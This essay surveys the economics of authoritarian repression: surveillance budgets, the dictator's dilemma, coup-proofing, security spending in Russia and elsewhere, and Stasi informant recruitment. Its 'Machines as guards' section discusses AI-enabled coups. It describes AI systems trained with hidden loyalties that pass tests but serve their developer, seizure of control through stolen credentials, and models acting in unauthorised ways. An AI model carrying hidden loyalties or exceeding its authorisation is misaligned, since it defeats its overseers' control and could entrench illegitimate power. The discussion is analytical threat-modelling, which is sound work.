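*Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (Harrison, 2002) models a dictator who can keep output high and stable through harsh coercion, partly because producers believe the threats. Rising coercion costs and a loss of reputation can then bring the system down suddenly, even though it looked stable until then. Harrison finds the Soviet facts consistent with a collapse set off by the strikes of 1989.

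Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman add control of information as another way to hold power. They distinguish "fear dictatorships", which rely on open violence, from "spin dictatorships", whose rulers use the media and managed elections to persuade people that they govern well. If spin replaces violence, a ruler who gets better at propaganda will need fewer police.

Other economists have found that repression and propaganda can also increase together, because propaganda works better on the rest of the public once the regime has silenced the most sceptical citizens. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, conclude that the relationship depends on how easily the ruler can build a repressive apparatus. When building one is moderately difficult, a ruler who can manage information chooses more repression than one who cannot. When the ruler is largely free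 to choose any level of repression, information control replaces some of it. Cheap AI propaganda could therefore raise or lower a regime's spending on police.

### Digital surveillance in Chinese counties

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) provides the most direct evidence on whether surveillance saves money. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens does best to spend on welfare and public services for everyone, which satisfies the moderates and leaves the radicals without followers. Buying off the radicals would cost more than imprisoning them, and they might take the money and protest anyway, so the ruler does better to arrest them once surveillance can identify them. Xu therefore expects surveillance to increase spending on security and reduce spending on welfare.

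Xu tested this using China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

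Counties received the system at different times, so Xu could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counties that had the system with the change over the same years in counties that did not. If security spending rose by 30 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second, the estimated effect of surveillance would be 10 percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

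For the first phase, Xu used the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Xu treated the roughly 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) that had won ministry awards for their work on the project as having finished on time, and compared them with the other 280 or so. To study the cameras, Xu compared the number of political prisoners in about 660 pilot counties, which received cameras in three waves between 2008 and 2012, with the number in the remaining counties. These counts were based on 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 in a database that a US congressional commission maintains.

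| Outcome | Phase | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | Databases and identity checks | +3.6% to +11.6% |
| Security spending per county | Databases and identity checks | +28.8 million yuan |
| Welfare spending per county | Databases and identity checks | −30.7 million yuan |
| Agriculture spending per county | Databases and identity checks | −9.9 million yuan |
| Education spending per county | Databases and identity checks | No clear effect |
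| Political prisoners per county per year | Cameras | +0.08 to +0.10 (average 0.13) |
| Hospital beds | Cameras | −2.4% |
| Grain production | Cameras | About −5% |

The range for security spending comes from two statistical models that err in opposite directions, and a third method gave 6.9 percent. The prisoner result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common. The cameras had no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils. The negative figures for welfare spending mean that it grew more slowly in counties with the system than elsewhere, not necessarily that it shrank.

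These results resemble those of the tinpot who replaced favours with police. Welfare and agriculture lost about 41 percent more than security gained. Xu includes the uncertain education figure and puts the gap at about 60 percent. Xu argues that a county that was merely short of money would have cut services only by as much as it added to security. County leaders also have incentives to make this trade, because their careers depend on keeping the county calm and they can spend the savings on building projects that impress their superiors.

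On these figures, a county with the system saved about 12 million yuan a year. But the central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, and the county budgets leave that expense out, so the Chinese state as a whole may have saved nothing. The estimates in yuan also depend heavily on counties with large budgets, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size in a typical county.

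The study has other weaknesses. The budget data cover only two years after the first phase ended. Prefectures that win police awards may also have ambitious police chiefs who would have obtained more money anyway, and Xu's checks for earlier trends reduce this concern but do not remove it. The fall in grain production is weaker evidence than the budget figures, because production could also fall in a pilot county that was losing farmland to a growing city. No one can calculate a cost per arrest from the results, because the spending and prisoner figures belong to different phases of the project.

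The effect on arrests may also have been temporary. By 2017, the average number of political prisoners in counties with and without pilot cameras had converged. Xu suggests that the police may have already caught most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that surveillance makes ordinary citizens in China more compliant at first, but that this effect also weakens as people get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk of disobeying.

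### Hidden loyalty and divided rulers

Loyalty is harder for a ruler to measure than the number of police officers. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think, a problem Wintrobe calls the dictator's dilemma. In December 1989, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in the Bucharest square where tens of thousands had cheered him in 1968. People in the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

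Gehlbach and colleagues model this dilemma by assuming that people always cheer a popular ruler but cheer an unpopular one only out of fear. Suppose a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular before anyone hears the crowd. If fear makes people cheer an unpopular ruler half the time, hearing cheers raises that chance to 57 percent. If fear makes them cheer 90 percent of the time, hearing cheers raises it only to 43 percent.

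The ruler then has to decide whether to call out the security forces. A moderately repressive ruler may gamble that the cheers are genuine, as Ceaușescu did. A very repressive ruler learns almost nothing from cheers but already has the forces on the payroll, so it makes sense to call them out every time, even when there is no threat. Because rulers cannot tell who is loyal, they pay for repression they do not need.

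Better surveillance should reduce this waste, which is why surveillance matters so much in Xu's theory. But Xu accepts that more arrests could teach people to hide their views, and so expects governments to conceal much of their repression.

Bryan Caplan (1999), reviewing Wintrobe's book, doubts that rulers can buy the public's loyalty as the model assumes. A new dam benefits supporters and opponents alike, so a self-interested citizen has no reason to become a supporter in return. The argument does not apply to officials, because a ruler can pay them more than they would earn elsewhere and dismiss them for disloyalty. Caplan's argument also raises a difficulty for Xu's theory, because people receive universal welfare whether or not they protest. Xu could reply that welfare can reduce protest without being exchanged for loyalty, because contented people have less to protest about.

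Caplan thinks that people take political risks mainly to express their beliefs. If so, no amount of money would win over some opponents. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski 2013) likewise treats legitimation, people's belief that a regime has the right to rule, as a support separate from repression and co-optation. If such beliefs matter, a regime could lose support even while it pays as much for loyalty as before.

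The basic model has one ruler with one budget. *A more general model* (1998), another chapter of Wintrobe's book, lists a leader's closest associates and the army among those who depose dictators, and police may also have their own aims. Even loyal officials can face different costs than the ruler does. In Xu's study, the ministry in Beijing paid for most of the surveillance, while county governments kept the savings on welfare. A county leader therefore had good reason to want the system whether or not it was worth what Beijing spent.

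## The cost of watching the security forces

A county leader who wants too many cameras wastes Beijing's money, but a general or secret police chief with aims of his own can overthrow the ruler. The ruler therefore needs people to monitor the security forces, and others to monitor those people.

If each watcher can supervise ten people, an apparatus of 100,000 agents needs 10,000 watchers, who need 1,000 watchers of their own, and so on up to one person at the top. These 11,111 watchers add only about 11 percent to the payroll. The larger problems are that orders and reports lose accuracy as they pass through the layers, and that the people near the top can turn the apparatus against the ruler.

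Secret police are particularly hard to watch. Scharpf and Gläßel point out in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* that these units work in secrecy, have wide autonomy, and are experts in counterespionage, so even rival agencies struggle to control them. Erich Mielke, who ran East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, worried about his own staff.

### Control loss

The economist Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used the loss of accuracy between layers to explain why firms do not grow for ever. He measured control by α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If α is the same at every level, the fraction that survives the whole chain is

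A = α^(n − 1)

where n is the number of levels, counting the top one. A ruler with six layers of subordinates has n = 7. If each layer passes on 90 percent of what the layer above intended, the lowest layer carries out 0.9^6, or about 53 percent, of what the ruler wanted.

Information can be distorted as it passes through a hierarchy even when nobody disobeys. Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which each person redrew the previous person's copy of a picture. After eighteen people, an owl had become a recognisable cat. The distortion is greater when subordinates have their own aims or when local officials falsify their reports.

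A ruler can cut the number of layers by putting more people under each supervisor, but supervisors then have less time for each person. The table shows this for a force of 4,096 front-line agents. The figures for weaker supervision are invented.

| People under each supervisor | Layers below the ruler | Supervisors, including the ruler | Intentions carried out if every layer passes on 90% | Share each layer passes on if wider spans weaken supervision | Intentions carried out in that case |
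|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 53% | 90% | 53% |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 66% | 88% | 60% |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| 64 | 2 | 65 | 81% | 50% | 25% |

Of these choices, eight people under each supervisor is best for the ruler when supervision gets worse as groups grow, though 64 would be best if it did not.

Control loss makes a bigger force a little less efficient. With eight people under each supervisor, a fifth layer multiplies the number of front-line agents by eight, but the work they do as intended by only about seven (8 × 0.88). If everyone earns the same, each unit of that work costs about 14 percent more. Tainter would call this a diminishing return, but it is small for a force that has grown eightfold.

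van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers and then gives worse orders. Control collapsed within 100 decision periods in eight of the ten runs they report. But an earlier version, in which the quality of the answers fell only in proportion to the quality of the questions, produced no such collapse. It appeared after they made poor questions do disproportionate damage, so the result depends heavily on that assumption.

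The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz disputed Williamson's conclusion. They argued that control loss does not limit the size of a firm if workers cannot tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this holds only under implausible assumptions, and cite a mathematical refutation. Calvo and Wellisz's argument may still hold to some degree where software can inspect any officer's messages at any moment.

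### Soldiers who could seize the state

Control loss makes an apparatus less useful, but a well-controlled army can also be dangerous if its commander, rather than the government, controls it. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study governments that know a strong army may later stage a coup. Such a government can pay soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive, or keep the army too small to carry one out.

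Suppose a successful coup would let the soldiers share $10 billion of state revenue a year, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. An army of 100,000 has a 30 percent chance of success, so each soldier can expect $30,000 a year from trying. To keep them loyal, the government has to pay each at least that much, or $3 billion in all, even if they would otherwise work for $5,000. If it halves the army and the chance of success falls to 10 percent, each soldier can expect $20,000, and loyalty costs $1 billion. The government saves $2 billion but has only half as many soldiers to put down an uprising.

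In this example, the cost of loyalty equals the chance of a successful coup multiplied by the revenue at stake. If revenue doubles, the cost doubles too but takes the same share of the budget, so growth alone does not make the guards unaffordable. However, the soldiers must believe that the money will keep coming, and a government that stops paying them altogether is in much greater danger.

In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, the political scientist Svolik (2012) explains why rulers don't keep their armies small. Police and internal security agencies handle everyday repression, but they lack the personnel, equipment and training to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands of people. Only the army can do that, and the resources it needs to do so also enable it to act against the ruler. Soldiers can then demand privileges well beyond what the work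 requires. Svolik suggests that the businesses run by the Egyptian and Syrian armies may be a modern version of the bonuses that Roman emperors paid their guards.

Tunisia's rulers, Habib Bourguiba and then Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, deliberately kept the army small and poorly equipped, and barred soldiers even from joining the ruling party. They rarely used the army against unrest, and each time it returned to barracks afterward. But when protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010–11, the army's chief of staff refused to help, and Ben Ali fled.

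Cuba in the 1930s was at the opposite extreme, because its governments could not keep order without the army. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused.

Between these extremes, neither side knows how far it can push the other. Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, forced one army chief to resign in 1998. A year later, when Sharif was less popular, he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army overthrew his government. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) predicts that military intervention is most likely when the threat of mass unrest is moderate, and finds support for this in data on many countries. An absence of coups can therefore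 mean that the ruler fully controls the army, or that the army already gets whatever it wants.

The effect of cheaper surveillance is hard to predict. If surveillance prevents most unrest, a ruler who faces a moderate threat may no longer need the army at home. But a ruler who has been giving in to the generals might become confident enough to defy them, which could provoke a coup that would not otherwise have happened.

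### Choosing and rewarding the guards

A ruler can also look for guards who are less likely to rebel. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this choice in a paper on dictators and their viziers, which Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Competent deputies are better at judging which plots are dangerous, so they also know when joining one would be to their advantage.

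Suppose one plot in five is strong. A competent deputy stops every weak plot but joins the strong ones, which succeed 80 percent of the time, so 16 percent of all plots bring down the ruler. A mediocre deputy cannot tell strong plots from weak ones and stays loyal out of caution. Strong plots then succeed 30 percent of the time and weak ones 5 percent, so the total risk is 10 percent and the mediocre deputy is the safer choice. But if only one plot in twenty is strong, the competent deputy is safer, with a risk of 4 percent compared with about 6 percent for the mediocre one. Weak rulers, who face more serious plots, therefore have more reason to tolerate incompetence. Other scholars think a ruler should always hire skilled guardians and limit the resources they command.

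Scharpf and Gläßel looked at the same problem from the recruits' side. Of the 4,287 Argentine army officers they studied, 152 served between 1975 and 1983 in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the dictatorship's kidnappings and killings. The army forced out officers who repeatedly missed promotion, and those with poor grades from the military academy were most at risk. An otherwise average infantry officer who had graduated at the top of his class had a 2.5 percent chance of serving in the battalion, compared with 9 percent for one who had graduated at the bottom.

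Scharpf and Gläßel conclude that weak officers took unpleasant work to save their careers, and that regimes accepted them because people with few other prospects try hard to please. Their loyalty is therefore fairly cheap, since the ruler can reward it partly with promotions. However, class rank explains only a small part of who joined, and it measures success at an academy, which may be a poor guide to talent for spying. The general staff also decided who got in, so the figures reflect both the officers' wishes and those of their superiors.

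The same ambition can work against the ruler. In a 2026 book based on data from 15,000 Argentine officers, Scharpf and Gläßel find that officers with stalled careers may join a repressive unit to impress the ruler, or join a coup in the hope of doing better under the next one (summarised in University of Copenhagen, *Banal but brutal*, 2026). A ruler who relies on officers worried about their careers has to keep finding them posts.

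Guards who never plot may still neglect their work. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models a security agent who can use political influence to take part of the ruler's income, or make money from corruption that leaves that income untouched. Yet in the model ruler and agent are both better off, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when political influence is the agent's only temptation. One plausible reason is that a ruler can settle a political demand by giving the agent a share of the income, which the agent then wants to protect. The income of a police chief who profits from smuggling depends less on how well he does his job.

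Corruption also makes security budgets a misleading measure of control. *Strength in Numbers?*, a formal model of repression in authoritarian regimes, links higher security spending to lower repressive capacity when corruption and similar problems in the services get worse. In that case, a rising budget may be a sign that control is weakening.

### Divided agencies

Many rulers set their guards against one another. Saddam Hussein had several intelligence agencies and several armed forces outside the regular army that only he coordinated. Each could watch the others, so a plotter in one had to worry about the rest.

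Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that guarding against coups makes a ruler less able to deal with popular unrest. Preventing coups requires several competing agencies staffed from a narrow and trusted part of society, while dealing with unrest requires one coordinated agency that recruits widely and knows the population well. Divided agencies gather poorer intelligence, so they cannot pick out opponents precisely, and their agents have reasons to escalate violence. A unified agency can rely more on surveillance and early, targeted arrests.

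Chile fits the argument. Its intelligence services were divided from 1973 to 1977 and had a coordinating agency from then on, and violence was higher in the regime's early years. But a new dictatorship might kill fewer people later because it has already dealt with its main opponents, so Greitens also compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines in detail.

Her figures on staff suggest another difficulty.

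| Regime | Organisation | People per member of the security staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | Divided | 5,090 |
| Chile, early 1970s | Divided | 2,600 |
| Philippines under Marcos, 1980s | Divided | 1,120 |
| East Germany, officers only | Unified | 166 |
| Taiwan | Unified | 132 |

The unified systems in this table had far more staff relative to their populations, which may explain some of their better intelligence. A country of 10 million would need about 76,000 staff to match Taiwan's ratio but only about 9,000 to match the Philippines'. A ruler who unifies the agencies may be able to keep order with fewer killings, but may also have to pay many more staff.

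Argentina fits Greitens's argument less well. Battalion 601 had the kind of coordinating authority that Greitens looks for in a unified system, because other intelligence agencies had to pass it their information. Yet the military regime killed about 1,280 people a year, compared with 18 in Brazil. The junta was fighting armed insurgents and believed they were backed by a much larger hidden enemy, so coordination may have made the killing more efficient. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, note that recent studies link secret police surveillance to less physical abuse, but they consider the evidence unclear.

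### Machines as guards

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make human enforcers unnecessary. Their 2025 paper, which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), is about how a small group could seize power, but much of the reasoning also applies to a ruler who wants to keep it. Until now, anyone who ruled by force has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did their work and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer have to win over the soldiers and officials.

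Such machines would address most of the problems above. The ruler could send the same order directly to every unit, with no chain of officers to distort it. He would not have to give drones factories or immunity from prosecution, and they would have no careers to protect. Large crowds would not have led an army of drones to abandon Ben Ali. If their training worked, the ruler could also make them highly competent without giving them any ambition to replace him.

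Replacing soldiers with machines would not remove everyone who could betray the ruler. Engineers have to build the systems, administrators decide who may give them orders, and security staff protect the passwords and update the software. In the earlier example, the cost of loyalty depended on the chance of a successful coup and the revenue at stake, not on the number of soldiers. If 200 engineers could take over the machines with the same 30 percent chance of success, keeping them loyal would cost $3 billion, as much as the ruler had paid 100,000 soldiers. Each engineer would receive $15 million.

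A ruler could reduce the risk of a takeover more easily with 200 people than with 100,000. He could watch each of the 200 closely, require several people to approve any change, and make sure no one knows the whole system. These precautions might bring the chance of a successful takeover well below 30 percent. They would also slow repairs, and the ruler would need someone expert enough to tell whether the engineers were following the rules.

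Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about hidden loyalties. A developer could train a system to pass every test but serve the developer when it mattered. An intruder who stole the right credentials might not need to train anything. The more faithfully a machine follows whoever holds those credentials, the more valuable the credentials are to a rival. A plotter has to persuade many human soldiers, risking exposure each time, but may need to compromise only one office to control obedient machines.

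Governments could buy systems from several suppliers so that no single developer controlled them all. Davidson and his co-authors recommend this to guard against coups, and a dictator could do it for much the same reason that Saddam Hussein kept several intelligence agencies. Using several suppliers need not damage intelligence as badly as dividing human agencies does, because the ruler could pool the data and divide only the control of the weapons. But whoever ran the shared database would then be very powerful.

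The machines might also act in ways nobody intended. In 2026, leading models still sometimes pursued tasks in ways their developers had not authorised, and methods for detecting this remained imperfect. A ruler would only need machines more dependable than human officers, who also disobey. But copies of one model are likely to share the same faults. If ten units each had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing an order, all ten would refuse one order in 10 billion, but if they ran the same faulty software, they might all refuse one in ten. Human units are not fully independent either, since soldiers who see others defect may follow, but a ruler often has time to send in troops from elsewhere.

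Keeping human officers as a check on the machines would bring back the people the ruler wanted to do without. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they cannot easily use humans to control it. The same would be true of a ruler who automated the army because he distrusted his generals.

The changeover to machines could be the most dangerous period. Officers who learned that machines would replace them would have stalled careers and declining bargaining power but would still command troops, so they would have good reason to act against the ruler before the machines were ready. The ruler could try to buy them off with pensions and ceremonial posts, but that would make the guards more expensive for some years before their cost fell.

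## Measuring what autocracies spend on internal security

Pensions for unwanted generals would probably not appear in a budget for internal security. Cooper (2026), in *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, a study of Russian military spending, estimates that Russia will pay service people about 600 billion roubles in pensions in 2026, which the budget counts as "social policy". Anyone using budgets to judge whether control is getting costlier first has to check what each line includes.

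### What budgets leave out

An ideal measure would include everything a regime spends on detecting and stopping organised opposition, and nothing else. Published security budgets cover a lot of ordinary police work, such as directing traffic and investigating burglaries, and leave out much of the cost of political control.

Governments often classify the budgets of their secret services. About 12.5 trillion of the 42.3 trillion roubles in Russia's amended 2025 budget were classified, according to Cooper. Most of this was for defence, but it also included the whole budget of the directorate that protects the country's leaders and main state institutions. Some regimes pay for paramilitary forces out of the defence budget, or for political inspectors out of the ruling party's funds. A city may buy surveillance cameras with money from land sales or fines that never passes through the national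 budget.

Others bear some of the cost without payment from the state. A 2016 Russian law requires telecoms companies to store customers' calls and messages for up to six months at their own expense. Schools and universities lose staff time when teachers have to report on students. Informants may also work for nothing. If 100,000 informants each work two hours a week for 50 weeks, and their time is worth $5 an hour, they contribute $50 million of labour a year.

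These gaps distort totals more than trends. If a state spends $10 billion openly and $2 billion secretly, and both amounts rise by a fifth, the published budget gives the right growth rate. But if the state also makes telecoms companies take over $1 billion of the open spending, the published budget rises by only a tenth, although spending across the whole country still rises by a fifth.

### Public order and safety

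The main international standard for classifying government spending is the Classification of the Functions of Government, or COFOG. Its third division, "public order and safety" (COFOG 03), covers police, fire services, law courts, prisons and related research, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. This division is useful because it applies the same definitions to every country and includes local government, but it does not separate political policing from other public order spending, and it relies on governments to report honestly.

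Public order and safety budgets include large items that have nothing to do with repression. The Cypriot business site CBN reports that EU governments spent €40.6 billion on fire services in 2023, or 0.5 percent of all their spending. That is about a seventh of what they spent on public order and safety.

National budgets use their own categories. Russia's chapter for "national security and law and order" covers the Interior Ministry, the National Guard, and the security and intelligence services. It also includes civil defence, which the European Commission's outline of COFOG places under defence, but leaves out the courts, which Russia pays for under general state administration. Cooper's estimate of military spending for 2026 includes about 447 billion roubles for the National Guard and 268 billion for the border service. Adding his military total to the security chapter would count these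 amounts twice. Together they come to about 715 billion roubles, almost a fifth of the chapter.

News reports often combine defence and security spending. Meduza's *How does the Kremlin want the loyalist media to report* (2026) gives a combined figure of 44 percent of planned Russian spending in 2027. That is 21.3 trillion roubles, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Бюджет России на 2027 год* (2026), and 17.1 trillion of it is for defence. The remaining 4.2 trillion for internal security is less than 9 percent of the budget. It is also almost the same as the government had planned for 2027 a year earlier, whereas planned defence spending has risen by 27 percent. The war explains the record total, and there is no sign in these figures of a sudden rise in the cost of control.

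Comparing internal security with defence can also mislead. EU governments spent 1.7 percent of GDP on public order and safety in 2023 and 1.3 percent on defence, according to Eurostat's *Government expenditure on defence* (2025). China has also budgeted more for internal security than for its army, which people sometimes treat as a sign of a police state, but the comparison doesn't show that by itself.

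### Counting guards

Other data cover security forces and their staff instead of money. Erica De Bruin's State Security Forces dataset records which armed forces and police units 110 countries had between 1960 and 2010 and who commanded them. It is useful for studying how rulers divide their agencies, but it contains no budgets. Counts of staff, such as the ones Greitens collected, avoid the problem of converting currencies, but they depend heavily on who counts as staff, since a secret police force may have many more informants than officers.

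Arjun Jayadev and Samuel Bowles took the broadest view in *Guard Labor* (2006), estimating the share of the labour force that enforces contracts and protects or seizes property instead of producing anything. Their count includes police, soldiers, prison officers, private guards, and supervisors who make other employees work. The widest version adds prisoners and unemployed people, on the theory that the threat of unemployment disciplines those with jobs. On that definition, guard labour made up roughly a quarter of the US labour force by the early 2000s, several times its share in 1890. Across countries, the share tended to be higher where incomes were more unequal.

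Guard labour includes private enforcement that government budgets don't show. But it also counts workers such as warehouse supervisors in Ohio, who have no part in political control, so a democracy with many supervisors can score higher than a dictatorship with a large secret police. The measure would also fall if cameras replaced guards, even if the cameras watched more people.

### Low violence

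Repression scores, such as the Political Terror Scale, rate countries on how much imprisonment, torture and political killing takes place. They don't measure how much effort a regime puts into repression, which can vary widely for the same result.

Suppose one country has 400 protests in a year and the police use force at four of them, because the government tolerates the rest. In another, the secret police frighten off almost every organiser, so there are only eight protests, and the police again use force at four. The count of violent incidents is the same in both countries, though the second government has far more control and probably spends far more on it. Violence could rise in the second country if its secret police became less effective and more protests took place.

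Where there is little violence and many independent unions, newspapers and opposition parties operate openly, the state probably exercises little control. If none of these exist, fear is the more likely explanation for the lack of violence, though some of the public may simply be content. Scores are also hard to compare over time because human rights monitors have become stricter and better informed, as the political scientist Christopher Fariss pointed out in 2014. A country's score can therefore stay the same while its conduct improves.

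### One budget, several verdicts

Even for a single budget line, how large the spending looks depends on what it is compared with. In September 2025 the Kyiv Independent's *Kremlin plans record spending hike on law enforcement and security agencies* reported a planned 13 percent rise in Russian security spending, to a record 3.91 trillion roubles. Parliament then cut the figure slightly. The table compares the final 2026 budget with the amended 2025 budget, using Cooper's figures and a population of about 146 million.

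| Russia's security chapter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roubles | 3,449 billion | 3,827 billion | +11% |
| Roubles at 2025 prices | 3,449 billion | 3,583 billion | +4% |
| Roubles per head at 2025 prices | 23,600 | 24,500 | +4% |
| Share of the federal budget | 8.2% | 8.7% | +0.5 points |
| Share of GDP | 1.62% | 1.63% | almost none |

Most of the record increase is inflation. Security's share of the budget rose partly because the government planned to cut total spending after inflation, mainly on defence, but that plan has not held. Meduza's *Putin signs Russia’s 2027–2029 budget, which allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles* (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that actual military spending in 2026 could approach 17 trillion roubles instead of the 12 trillion budgeted. If that happens and nothing else changes, security's share will be about 7.8 percent, lower than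 in 2025.

The share of GDP is uncertain too. The 2026 GDP figure is a forecast from September 2025, and the Russian economy turned out smaller in 2025 than that forecast assumed. Applying the forecast's growth rates to the actual 2025 figure gives a share of 1.66 percent, which is a slight increase rather than almost no change. A change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in a single year is too small to mean anything.

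The result is clearer for Andorra, a democracy with no regular army. Its spending on public order and security rose 3.2 percent in 2025 to €72.5 million, but fell slightly as a share of both the budget and GDP, according to alto.ad's *Andorra Boosts Public Order Spending to €72.5M in 2025, Up 3.2%* (2026).

Comparing countries by dollars per head is even worse. Russia's security chapter comes to roughly $300 a person and EU spending on public order to about €650, but Russian police officers earn much less, so each dollar buys more police time.

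### Why police get dearer

Wages also affect comparisons over time. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that live music kept getting more expensive. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Wages rise across the economy as other industries become more productive, so a service that doesn't become more productive costs more and more per unit. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

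Much police work is labour-intensive. Staff costs made up €58 million of Andorra's €72.5 million in spending. Staff account for a larger share of defence and public-order spending in the EU than in other global powers, according to the Bank of Spain article *Public spending on defence, public order and safety in Spain* (2024).

The cost of a unit of police work is an officer's pay divided by the amount of work the officer does, so it grows at roughly the growth rate of pay minus that of police productivity. Suppose a state has 100,000 officers who each earn $10,000, and wages grow by 3 percent a year after inflation. After 20 years each officer earns about $18,060, and the wage bill has risen from $1 billion to $1.8 billion. If the officers do the same work as before, each patrol costs 81 percent more.

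The cost per unit of control rises here because officers earn more. This has nothing to do with complexity, since Tainter's argument requires extra officers to achieve less. If GDP also grows by 3 percent a year, police wages remain the same share of it, so control is no less affordable. The cost disease strains a budget only if police pay outpaces the economy, tax revenue falls behind, or the state needs more officers.

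It therefore makes sense to adjust security budgets for wages as well as prices. Russia's economy ministry expected average pay to rise by about 7.6 percent in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. If the entire security chapter were spent on staff whose pay rose at that rate, the 11 percent increase would fund about 3 percent more staff.

A ruler can avoid paying market wages by using conscripts, as Egypt does in its riot police, but this shifts the cost to the conscripts in lost earnings. Software is a more lasting remedy, but only for the work it can do. Suppose half of the $1 billion originally paid for reading letters and half for making arrests. If software cuts the cost of reading to $50 million but arrests still require the same number of officers, 20 years of wage growth will raise the cost of arrests to about $903 million. Total spending will then be almost back to $1 billion, nearly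 all of it for arrests, though its share of GDP will be only about half what it was.

### Three autocracies compared

The table compares budget figures for three autocracies with two democratic benchmarks. The Russian figure is the 4.2 trillion roubles planned for 2027, measured against an older GDP forecast. The Saudi finance ministry budgeted 121 billion riyals for "security and regional administration" in 2025. Vietnam's National Assembly gave the Ministry of Public Security a little over 110 trillion dong for 2024.

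| | Year | What the figure covers | Share of GDP | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2027 | National security and law and order | about 1.6% | about 9% (federal) |
| Saudi Arabia | 2025 | Security and regional administration | 2.5–3% | 9% |
| Vietnam | 2024 | Ministry of Public Security | about 1% | about 5% |
| EU average | 2023 | Public order and safety | 1.7% | about 3.5% |
| Andorra | 2025 | Public order, security and justice | 1.8% | 5.9% |

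The autocracies' spending on internal security does not stand out as a share of GDP. EU members' spending ranged from 1.0 percent of GDP in Denmark and Luxembourg to 2.8 percent in Bulgaria in 2015, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary spends above EU average on public order, safety*. The budget shares are not comparable, though they look more striking, because Russia's is a share of federal spending only, while the EU's is a share of spending at all levels of government, including pensions. Spending at all levels in Russia is close to twice the federal budget, so the equivalent Russian share would be between 4 and 5 percent.

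The figures for the three autocracies are not good enough for a ranking. The Saudi budget line includes the offices of regional governors. The Vietnamese ministry also runs prisons and the fire service, while provinces may pay for some policing from their own budgets. All three figures are for planned spending, and Russia's defence budget shows how far actual spending can differ from the plan.

The figures are good enough to show that an autocracy need not openly spend a much larger share of its economy on internal security than a democracy does. They cannot show what total control would cost, because none of these governments has clearly achieved it and much of their spending is hidden. The countries that publish figures may also be unrepresentative. North Korea, which probably comes closer to total control than any of them, publishes no budget for its secret police.

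## The Stasi: surveillance by paid staff and informants

East Germany once kept its secret police as well hidden as North Korea does now, but the state collapsed and left many of the Stasi's records behind. Historians can use them to count the Stasi's staff almost exactly and its informants roughly. They can also see how much labour it took to watch 16 million people closely when humans had to do most of the listening and reading.

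### How officers made a file

Recruiting an informant usually began when the Stasi wanted to know more about a particular place, such as a factory or a university. The Bundesarchiv's *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), teaching notes from the German Federal Archives, set out the steps. A case officer wrote a profile of the informant he needed, quietly looked through everyone who might fit, and collected reports on them from authorities and associations, often under a pretext. He then opened a preliminary file on the best candidate and secretly checked that person's opinions, career, friends and family. He arranged a first conversation only after these checks, and normally waited until the second or third to admit that he worked for the Stasi. Candidates who agreed usually wrote a pledge by hand and chose a cover name.

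In 1981 officers recruited a teenage girl in Bad Doberan this way. The state had put her in a children's home at nine, after jailing her mother, who had applied to emigrate. Her headteacher helped arrange the secret meeting. She later informed on people around her as a student in Dresden and Jena, until 1987.

After recruitment, officer and informant met every few weeks. The officer took the reports, set new tasks, listened to the informant's personal troubles and sometimes handed over a small bonus. He then wrote up the meeting, typists typed the report, and clerks entered the names in a card index. If someone in the reports looked suspicious, officers could open a file on that person too, and then tap their phone, read their letters or assign a team to follow them.

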